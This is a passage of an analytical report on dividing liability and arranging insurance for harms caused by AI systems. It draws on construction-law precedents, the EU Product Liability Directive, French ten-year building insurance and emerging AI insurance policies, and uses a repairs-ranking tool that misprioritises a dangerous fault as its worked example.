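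The flat owners receive the full award in both columns because the builder, L.U. Simon, owes it to them whatever happens to the consultants. If they had held only proportionate claims against the consultants, they would have received A$3,161,528 and lost the rest. The builder's liability without fault therefore protected them from the insolvency of firms they had not chosen. That protection would have failed if the builder had also become insolvent, which is why insurance matters.

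### Pafburn and the limits of passing on a share

In New South Wales, an owners corporation, the body that represents the owners of a block, sued its developer and builder for careless construction. The claim relied on the state's Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020, which introduced signed design declarations and also imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone who carries out construction work. The developer and builder named several other firms that they alleged were also at fault, and asked the courts to limit their own liability to a proportionate share.

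In December 2024, the High Court of Australia held in *Pafburn Pty Ltd & Anor v The Owners* that a developer and a builder could not reduce their liability by apportioning some of it to others who worked on the building. Under New South Wales's Design and Building Practitioners Act 2020, a developer or builder can't discharge its duty merely by taking care when it gives the work to someone else. Each is therefore liable for all of the construction work, as if it were an employer liable for its staff. The court did not decide whether either company had breached its duty.

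The judges split four to three, according to Piper Alderman's *The Pafburn Supremacy*. The lawyers Stevenson, Clohesy and Knight explain that developers and builders will now have to bring their own claims for contribution against the other firms. It is still unclear whether subcontractors and professionals such as architects can limit their liability to a share of the loss.

A similar rule for AI would make the company that sells the finished tool pay the victim in full, even if a model provider made the mistake. This would help victims who can't find out which company was at fault. But many of the companies that sell these tools are small and build on models from very large ones, and a single claim could bankrupt them before they recovered anything from the provider.

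### The same method for an AI system

Suppose that the housing association's repairs tool ranks requests by predicted cost, and a tenant writes "Socket crackles." A new socket costs €60, so the tool puts the message low on the list, and the association books an electrician for day 16. On day 12 the socket starts a fire that destroys the belongings of tenants in several flats, worth €600,000. Nobody is hurt. Each of the three organisations made a mistake:

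- The association chose predicted cost as the target without asking its own electricians, who knew that cheap faults can be dangerous.
- The software house did not question the target, although it held repair records in which many dangerous faults had cost very little.
- The laboratory had found in its own tests that the model underestimates the cost of repairs described in only a few words, but left this out of its documentation. If the software house had known, it would have corrected the scores, and the electrician would have come on day 9.

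If the tool had ranked requests by danger, the electrician would have come on the first day.

On these facts, a reasonable division would be 50% for the association, 35% for the software house and 15% for the laboratory. The association made the choice that caused most of the delay, and its own staff could have corrected that choice. The software house was the specialist in prediction and had evidence of the problem, but it knew less about housing than the association did. The laboratory kept quiet about something that only it knew, much as the fire engineer did at Lacrosse. Unlike the engineer, it did not know how its customer would use the product or that anyone was in danger.

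The Lacrosse architect was responsible for the faulty specification but bore the smallest share of the loss among the three consultants, because the builder had two specialists to check the specification. Nobody had hired the software house to do that kind of checking. If its contract had required it to test whether the target found dangerous faults, its position would be much closer to the fire engineer's, and it should carry the largest share.

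The division also depends on when the fire started. If it had started on day 7, the electrician would not have arrived in time even with complete documentation. The laboratory's omission, like the surveyor's failure to send a query, would then have made no difference. A court would have to reassess the other two parties' shares, and might settle on 60% and 40%.

| Facts | Association | Software house | Laboratory |
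|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 50%, €300,000 | 35%, €210,000 | 15%, €90,000 |
| The contract required the software house to test the target | 35%, €210,000 | 50%, €300,000 | 15%, €90,000 |
| The fire started on day 7 | 60%, €360,000 | 40%, €240,000 | Nothing |

The software house is probably the most likely of the three to become insolvent. If it did, proportionate liability would leave the tenants €210,000 short on the first set of facts. Under joint liability they would recover the full €600,000, with the association ultimately paying €461,538 and the laboratory €138,462. The tenants could also claim the whole sum from the laboratory first and leave it to recover the association's share. Large AI companies therefore have a strong reason to prefer proportionate liability, which the customers of their customers, such as the tenants, have as much reason to oppose.

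### Who counts as a manufacturer in the EU

The EU's Product Liability Directive uses joint liability. A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops or makes a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts.

This definition can include companies that wrote no code. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is a manufacturer, as is the business that developed it. Suppose a supermarket chain sells a household agent under its own name, and a software firm built the agent using a laboratory's model. If the agent turns on an oven in an empty kitchen and burns down a customer's home, the customer can claim from the chain or the software firm. The laboratory is also liable if its model was a defective component,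 though it has a defence if the fault lay in the finished product's design.

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If nobody in the EU is responsible on these grounds, a shop or other distributor may have to pay unless it names a responsible company or its own supplier within a month of being asked.

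The directive excludes purely financial loss, which leaves a large gap in its coverage of agents that handle money. ActuIA reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses.

If two or more companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, the injured person can recover the whole amount from any of them. The company that pays can then claim contributions from the others under national law. So if the repairs tool was defective, the tenants could collect the full €600,000 from the software house. They could instead collect it from the association if it counted as a manufacturer. Otherwise, they would have to bring any claim against the association under other law.

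The directive has one exception for small software suppliers. A manufacturer can't recover from the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a micro or small enterprise when it released the component and the manufacturer had agreed by contract to give up its claim. A start-up can therefore use a contract to avoid reimbursing the manufacturer, but it remains open to a claim from the victim.

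### Whether shares for AI would be arbitrary

A sceptic could call 50%, 35% and 15% invented numbers and say a court's percentages would be no better. Even the Lacrosse tribunal described dividing the loss as a broad judgement and did not calculate the shares. The surveyor's share fell by only three percentage points when one of its two failings no longer counted against it. Another careful judge might have given the architect 20% or 30%.

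The order of the shares had much firmer support. VCAT could compare the design with a written code and check each firm's contract for what it had agreed to do. A laboratory test had shown that the panels were combustible. Architects, surveyors and fire engineers gave evidence about their own fields, and VCAT took the legal test for dividing the loss from older cases. The hearing took 22 days, and the documents filled 91 volumes.

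A court hearing an AI case would lack much of this. No code prescribes how to choose a target for a repairs tool, and most of the EU's technical standards for high-risk systems are unfinished. The contracts may not say who should question the target. Experts may disagree about what a competent integrator does, and there are few earlier AI cases to compare. The Lacrosse percentages would not make up for what is missing, because the tribunal warned that many of its findings depended on that project's contracts and events.

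A court hearing an AI case could still have one advantage over the Lacrosse tribunal, which could not repeat the fire with different panels. If the software house has kept the version that ran, an expert can put the tenant's message through it again with a different target, and then with the short-message error corrected. The results would show how many days each mistake had added. They would give the court better evidence of causal potency than the tribunal had for the smoker, though they would not measure culpability.

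Joint liability also limits the harm from dividing the loss imprecisely. If the tenants can recover everything from one company, a mistake of ten percentage points makes one of the companies pay €60,000 too much but doesn't reduce what the tenants receive. Under proportionate liability, the same mistake can leave the tenants undercompensated if it assigns part of the loss to a company that can't pay.

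Companies can reduce the uncertainty further by agreeing default shares in their contracts. They could start with 50%, 35% and 15%, and list the facts that would change the split, such as proof that one of them knew of the danger and kept quiet. The agreement would bind only the companies, so the tenants could still claim the whole loss. The default would be crude, but a 22-day hearing could easily cost more than the €600,000 in dispute.

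## Arranging insurance that pays

If a court orders the software house to pay €210,000 for the socket fire, the tenants will get the money only if the company has it or has insured against the claim. Architects rely on professional indemnity insurance, which covers their liability to others for mistakes in their work. An AI supplier can buy similar cover, but several of the usual terms can leave claims over a wrong requirement uninsured.

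### How an architect's policy works

*Professional Indemnity Insurance* (2025), guidance from the UK's Architects Registration Board (ARB), describes the usual terms. A policy normally lasts 12 months and covers claims the architect reports during that time, even if the work is years old. Insurers call this "claims-made" cover. If an architect designed the college's library in 2019 and the college claims in 2026, the 2026 policy has to pay.

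Suppose strengthening the archive floor costs £400,000, and the policy has an excess of £10,000 and a limit of £250,000. The architect pays the first £10,000, the insurer pays the next £250,000, and the architect owes the remaining £140,000. If the practice can't pay that, the college bears that part of the loss. The insurer also pays the legal costs of defending the claim, which can far exceed the architect's fee even when the architect was not at fault.

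ARB expects architects to hold cover of at least £250,000 for each claim, and an architect who holds less has to justify it. According to RIBA, that minimum had not changed for 15 years by 2022. It would have covered only about a third of the Lacrosse architect's A$1.4 million share.

Architects must tell the insurer as early as possible about anything likely to lead to a claim, or the insurer may refuse to pay. They also need "run-off" cover after a practice closes, because an expired policy does not cover new claims. ARB expects at least six years of it, at the same level as in the practice's last year, but claims can arrive later than that. For example, English law allows claims until 2040 over an unfit home completed in 2010. If its architect retired in 2026 with six years of cover, the last eight years would be uninsured.

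Claims-made cover is risky for AI suppliers now because insurers are changing their terms. Suppose the software house delivered the repairs tool in 2025, and its insurer adds an AI exclusion when the policy renews in January 2027. If a tenant claims in March 2027, the old policy will have expired and the new one will exclude the claim. The software house might have kept its cover by reporting the badly ranked gas repairs before the renewal. ARB tells architects to contact former clients when a new exclusion affects old projects, and an AI contract should require the supplier to do the same.

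An architect's policy covers a wrong requirement only when the architect was at fault. If a competent architect would have asked about the rolling shelves, the insurer pays because the architect failed to ask. If the architect had no reason to ask, the architect owes nothing and the college bears the loss.

### Promises that the policy excludes

Professional indemnity policies usually exclude promises that a result will be fit for its purpose. According to an article on Mondaq, they cover a failure to use skill and care, but not contractual guarantees. One likely reason is that insurers can estimate how often competent people make mistakes, but not what those people will promise.

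Many of these exclusions restore the cover if the designer was also negligent. Højgaard had to pay for its failed foundations although it had been careful, so such a clause would have insured a careless designer in its position but not Højgaard itself.

The strictest liability can therefore be the least insured. Some insurers sell extensions that cover fitness for purpose, but the article warns that these are often complex and may not provide the necessary cover. If the housing association gets the software house to promise that every dangerous fault will go to the top of the list, it should ask to see the insurance for that promise. If the promise is uninsured, the association can recover only what the software house can pay from its own assets.

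Insurers can cover strict liability when the law defines it and makes everyone buy the cover. France requires most builders and architects to insure their ten-year liability.

### Two policies for one French house

A French law of 1978 requires two insurance policies for building work. The construction insurer SMABTP describes both in its guide, *Tout savoir sur la responsabilité décennale*. Builders and architects must insure their ten-year liability before work starts, and anyone who works without this cover risks six months in prison and a €75,000 fine. The owner buys the other policy, called *dommages-ouvrage*. The French government told the Assemblée nationale that this policy pays for all the repairs before anyone looks for the party at fault.

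The State does not have to buy the owner's policy when it builds for itself, and other public bodies and large companies need it only for housing. A public college in Lyon might not have the policy for its library, so a family house is a better example.

Suppose a family accepts a new house on 1 March 2021. The contractor laid exactly the foundations that the architect specified, but the specification assumed firmer ground than there was. In August 2026 the ground floor begins to sag. AQC's *Maison individuelle* (2021), a leaflet from the French agency for construction quality, sets out most of the steps that follow:

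1. The family first asks the builder to repair the floor. When that fails, it sends the owner's insurer a registered letter with the policy number, the address, the date of acceptance and a description of the damage. The insurer receives it on 1 September.
2. The insurer has ten days, until 11 September, to ask for missing information. Until the claim is complete, the later deadlines do not start to run (Verspieren's *Déclaration sinistre Dommages ouvrage*).
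3. An expert inspects the floor. Under an agreement between insurers, one expert can act for all the parties.
4. Within 60 days, by 31 October, the insurer must state whether the policy covers the damage.
5. Within 90 days, by 30 November, it must offer a sum. In some cases it can take up to 225 days, which would be 14 April 2027.
6. The family must spend the money on the repair, or it may have to pay it back.
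7. The owner's insurer recovers the cost from the liable builders and their ten-year insurers.

If the damage is under €1,800, the insurer can skip the expert and must make an offer within 15 days, according to *Assure-toi et la garantie dommages-ouvrage préfinancera* (2021). For other claims, French courts enforce the 60-day deadline strictly. *L'obligation de prise de position dans le délai de 60 jours* (Ajaccio, 2021) discusses a ruling that an insurer must answer within the 60 days even if it believes the owner has already reported the same damage.

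The family still gets its repair, even though the foundations met their specification and the specification was wrong. Cover under the owner's policy depends on how serious the damage is, and nobody has to show that the builder departed from the drawings. However, the policy excludes injuries, damaged furniture, lost rent, misuse, and breaches of contract that leave the house sound. If the floor had sagged because the family filled a study with tonnes of books, the insurer could call that misuse, and the family would have to argue about the brief again.

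The builder's policy has a different weakness. It covers only the trades the builder has declared. *La réduction proportionnelle de la garantie décennale n'est pas possible sans recherche* (Michel, 2026) describes a renovation so defective that the house had to be demolished. The builder had done carpentry, joinery and masonry, but had insured only the masonry. An appeal court made the insurer pay 9.06% of the loss, masonry's share of the contract price. In March 2026 the Cour de cassation quashed that decision, because the appeal court should first have asked whether the masonry defects alone justified demolition.

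An AI supplier could have the same problem if its policy lists "software development" but not advice on what a system should predict. The insurer might then argue that choosing the wrong thing to predict was a separate, uninsured activity.

### What the French system costs

Insurers collected about €805 million for owners' policies in 2023, up 28% from €631 million in 2020, according to Statista's *Volume of construction insurance premiums in France from 2005 to 2023* (2024). Part of the increase probably came from higher rates. The broker's note *Le marché de l'assurance construction* (Satec, 2023) reported that rates for owners' policies were still rising and that some insurers had stopped covering housing developments. Others had cut back on ten-year liability cover because it was not profitable enough in the long run, and claims were increasing.

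Builders pay a single premium when a site opens, and it covers that site for the full ten years even if the builder goes out of business, which solves the run-off problem. But the insurer has to invest the premium and still have enough to pay claims a decade later. *Some statistics concerning French Construction Insurance Market*, from the French insurance supervisor ACPR, notes that new entrants find it hard to compile reliable statistics when claims take so long to appear.

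Five insurers from elsewhere in the European Economic Area had to stop business within 24 months, before ACPR published its 2018 statistics. Four of them had sold owners' policies in France. An owner can therefore pay for ten years of cover from an insurer that closes before the ten years are up.

An AI supplier could also pay one premium at release to cover later claims, which would protect victims if the supplier closed. But the insurer would be pricing ten years of updates that nobody has written yet. A premium for each major version would be easier to calculate.

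### Fire and cladding cover after Grenfell

After the Grenfell fire, British architects found it increasingly hard to get insurance for claims about cladding and fire safety. The Architects Registration Board (ARB) eventually relaxed its rules, concluding in its *Professional Indemnity Insurance Guidance* that it could no longer require architects to hold insurance "that cannot be purchased".

Architects may now hold this cover with an "aggregate" limit, which is the most the insurer will pay for all such claims together. Suppose the owners of four blocks each bring a £200,000 cladding claim in the same year. With a limit of £250,000 per claim, the insurer could pay the full £800,000. If the £250,000 limit is aggregate, the architect is liable for the other £550,000. The cover can also be limited to direct losses, such as the cost of replacing the panels.

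Architects still can't take on work that their insurance completely excludes, and they should accept restrictions only after looking for full cover. But ARB does not treat it as misconduct if new exclusions make past work uninsurable.

Parliament lengthened the period for claims over old homes from 6 to 30 years while this cover was shrinking. Owners gained more time to claim against firms that had less insurance to pay them. A legislature that extends AI suppliers' liability could get the same result unless it first checks that insurers will cover that liability.

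### Insurers start to exclude AI

Until recently most policies did not exclude or even mention AI, so insurers paid for AI losses under ordinary policies. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which cover a business when it injures people or damages their property.

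*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three AI exclusion forms. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage under policies for products and completed work.

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system with "the ability to create content or responses", as Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports. A repairs tool built on a language model would probably fall under this definition. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost might not, because it produced only a score, although an insurer could argue that a score is a response. If the exclusion applies, the poisoned tenant's claim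 would be uninsured whether the build or the requirement was wrong.

Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use these forms. In July 2026 Jergler reported that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August and found no policy from a state-licensed ("admitted") insurer to replace the lost cover.

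Exclusions in professional policies can be broader. The insurer Berkley has written one that excludes "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. If the software house's professional policy had that clause, it would not cover the repairs tool, however the tool failed. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were becoming more common in both kinds of policy, and that most clients had not checked theirs.

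*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. That omission can be useful when a requirement is wrong. The law firm Fenwick notes that technology firms' professional policies could cover liability for software errors, and a software house's careless failure to question the cost target looks like ordinary professional negligence. The insurer may still dispute the claim, so express cover is safer. Some British insurers have begun to offer it, while American insurers are concentrating on exclusions (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

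### Policies written for AI

Some insurers now cover promises about an AI system's results, though architects' policies usually exclude promises of that kind. In early 2026 the Bermudian insurer Mosaic began offering up to €15 million of such cover with the reinsurer Munich Re. The cover pays when a model misses an accuracy target written into the policy. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives two examples of targets, catching 95% of defects and catching 98% of fraudulent transactions. Before agreeing to a target, the insurer compares the model's past predictions with what happened.

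This cover can fail to pay when the requirement itself is wrong. If the software house guarantees that the repairs tool will predict costs to within 10%, the tool can meet that target and still put gas faults at the bottom of the list. The health-care algorithm would probably have met a similar guarantee. The software house could instead guarantee that 98% of the faults that engineers later grade as dangerous will be in the top tenth of the list. The policy would then pay if the tool missed dangerous faults because it had been given the wrong target. But the insurer would need someone to collect records of which past faults were dangerous.

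Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes a liability policy that covers discrimination lawsuits, including those over a hospital's use of AI to decide which patients to admit first. A policy like this would suit the health-care algorithm better than an accuracy guarantee, because a lawsuit would trigger it even if the algorithm had met its target.

In another Munich Re example, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model, and the insurer pays for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. This is a promising test for wrong requirements because it compares the system with a competent person, whatever the specification required. For example, an experienced repairs officer would not have left a yellow boiler flame until last.

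Armilla (2025), a specialist AI insurer backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that covers a system's failure "to perform as intended", as well as errors and hallucinations that lead to damages. The word "intended" could cause a dispute, because the association intended to find dangerous repairs but also intended the tool to rank by cost, which it did.

Armilla has since widened the policy, with limits of up to $25 million per organisation. FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026) lists cover for claims over harmful outputs, agents' incorrect decisions and damage to other people's property. This wording is better for the tenants in the socket fire because it does not mention a specification. Before buying, the software house should still ask for a written answer on whether the policy pays if the system does what the customer asked for but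 the request itself was wrong.

Buying separate policies also risks a dispute over which insurer pays. If the software house gave bad advice about the target, one insurer could attribute the loss to the firm's professional services and another could attribute it to the model. In February 2026 Chaucer and Armilla introduced a structure with fixed rules on which policy pays. Chaucer's policy covers breaches, outages and technology services, while Armilla's covers losses from a model's behaviour when there has been no cyberattack.

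Insurers also inspect what they cover. Armilla includes an independent certification of the AI system with each policy. Munich Re examines how a developer builds, updates and monitors a model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses past results to estimate the chance that the model will underperform. Neither insurer describes checking whether the target matches what the customer actually needs. An assessor who received only the specification and the test results might well approve the repairs tool, so the association should also send the assessor its list of cases that the tool must never get wrong.

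### Why AI is hard to price

An insurer needs a history of claims to estimate how often losses occur. It also needs losses to be mostly independent, so that they do not all occur in one year, and designs to stay the same long enough for old claims to predict new ones.

| What insurers need | Buildings | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claims history | Decades of claims, but slow to appear | Little, although Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 |
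| Independent losses | Usually, unless many buildings share a product | Often not, because many customers share a model |
| Stable designs | Changes are rare and usually visible | Models, data and users can change every month |

A simple calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose an insurer covers n customers, each with a chance p of losing an amount L in a year. The expected total is n × p × L. If the losses are independent, the typical variation around that total, its standard deviation, is:

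L × √(n × p × (1 − p))

If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a €100,000 loss, it expects to pay €10 million a year, give or take about €1 million. A fund of €13 million would be enough in almost every year.

Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it harms them all. The insurer's average payout is still €10 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and then owes €1 billion at once.

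Lyons describes a badly adjusted AI inspection system that could pass an entire production run of faulty goods, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. The lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan expect insurers to strengthen their "aggregation" clauses, which treat linked losses as one claim with one limit. These clauses keep the insurer solvent, but victims have to share a sum meant for one of them.

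In construction, too, one fault can affect many structures. Many tall blocks had similar flammable panels, and the error in the J101 standard affected joints at more than one wind farm. The way insurers reduced cladding cover after Grenfell is therefore a useful guide to what AI insurers may do after their first very large loss.

Wrong requirements could make these shared losses worse. An insurer that spread its coverage across the ten most widely used health-care algorithms could still have faced the same mistake in each one, because different companies can choose the same bad target.

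Past performance also becomes less useful as conditions change. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two kinds of change. In "covariate shift", the inputs change, as when the association takes over homes for older people who describe faults differently. In "concept drift", the right answer for the same input changes, as when a new safety rule makes a once-cheap repair expensive. An insurer can watch for both by comparing predictions with outcomes, but this won't reveal a wrong target, because the tool can predict cost correctly even when cost is the wrong thing to predict.

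### Compulsory cover, pools and state backing

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to make liability insurance compulsory for operators of high-risk AI. The Parliament opposed a publicly funded EU compensation fund. The Commission did not include compulsory insurance in its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

The case for compulsory insurance is strongest when a small integrator owes an injured person the whole loss. Without insurance, the company may close and the victim may get nothing. But ARB's experience with cladding shows that a duty to insure does not work if nobody will sell the cover.

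France has a partial solution for builders who can't find an insurer. The Bureau central de tarification, a public pricing body, sets the premium at which an insurer must provide them with the compulsory cover, as INC's *Assurance construction* (2009) explains. A similar body for AI would have few past claims to base its premiums on. If it set them too low, insurers could leave the market or fail.

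Some owners still do not buy the *dommages-ouvrage* policy even though it is compulsory, according to a government body's June 2025 report cited in a question in the Assemblée nationale. Making insurance compulsory for AI companies would also let insurers decide which of them can operate. That could be useful if insurers understood the systems, but harmful if they judged the systems by the quality of the paperwork.

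A pooled fund would help with shared losses that a single insurer can't bear. American nuclear operators already have a version of this. Each buys private cover, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that cover. Model providers could pay into an AI fund according to how much customers use their models, because sharing a model links the customers' losses. Careful providers would object to paying for careless ones, and all of them could object to paying for a bad target that a customer chose. A levy based on each provider's claims record would answer the first objection, and recovering money from the customer could answer the second.

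The government could cover a loss too large for the pool. But if it did so for free, taxpayers would subsidise the riskiest systems and companies would have less reason to improve them. It would be better for the government to lend the pool money after a disaster and recover it through later levies.

A sensible first step would be to require insurance for physical injury in a few dangerous uses of AI, such as ranking ambulance calls. The limit should be low enough for insurers to offer, with a pool to cover larger losses. The law could also copy the best feature of the French owner's policy by requiring the insurer to pay the injured person within a fixed number of days and then recover the money from whichever company was liable. The French policy excludes injuries, so legislators would have to add them to their version.

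### Whether insurance makes designs safer

Insurance could make designers less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. French law limits this by forbidding builders to insure the excess on their ten-year cover. The insurer pays the owner in full and then collects the excess from the builder, so a mistake always costs the builder something. Trades that cause fewer serious defects also pay lower premiums.

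The French system also collects information about defects. Experts' reports on *dommages-ouvrage* claims go into a database called Sycodés, which is used to measure how often different defects occur (AQC's *Observatoire de la Qualité de la Construction 2021* (2021)). AQC uses the results to choose topics for its prevention work. A state-created fund supported the agency earlier, and builders have paid for it through their insurance since 2005 (AQC's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026)).

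Insurance could plausibly improve buildings in this way, but that doesn't prove it does. A count of defects can't show how many there would have been without compulsory insurance. British architects were also expected to carry insurance during the Grenfell refurbishment, and it did not prevent the mistakes there, although one disaster can't show that insurance has no effect.

The database may be the part of the French system most worth copying for AI. Public incident databases rarely hold a developer's prompts, objectives and test results, but an insurer can demand them before it pays a claim. Insurers may keep this information to themselves and use it to price their own policies. A law on compulsory AI cover could therefore require them to send a shared agency an anonymous report of every claim, including whether the system had met its specification.
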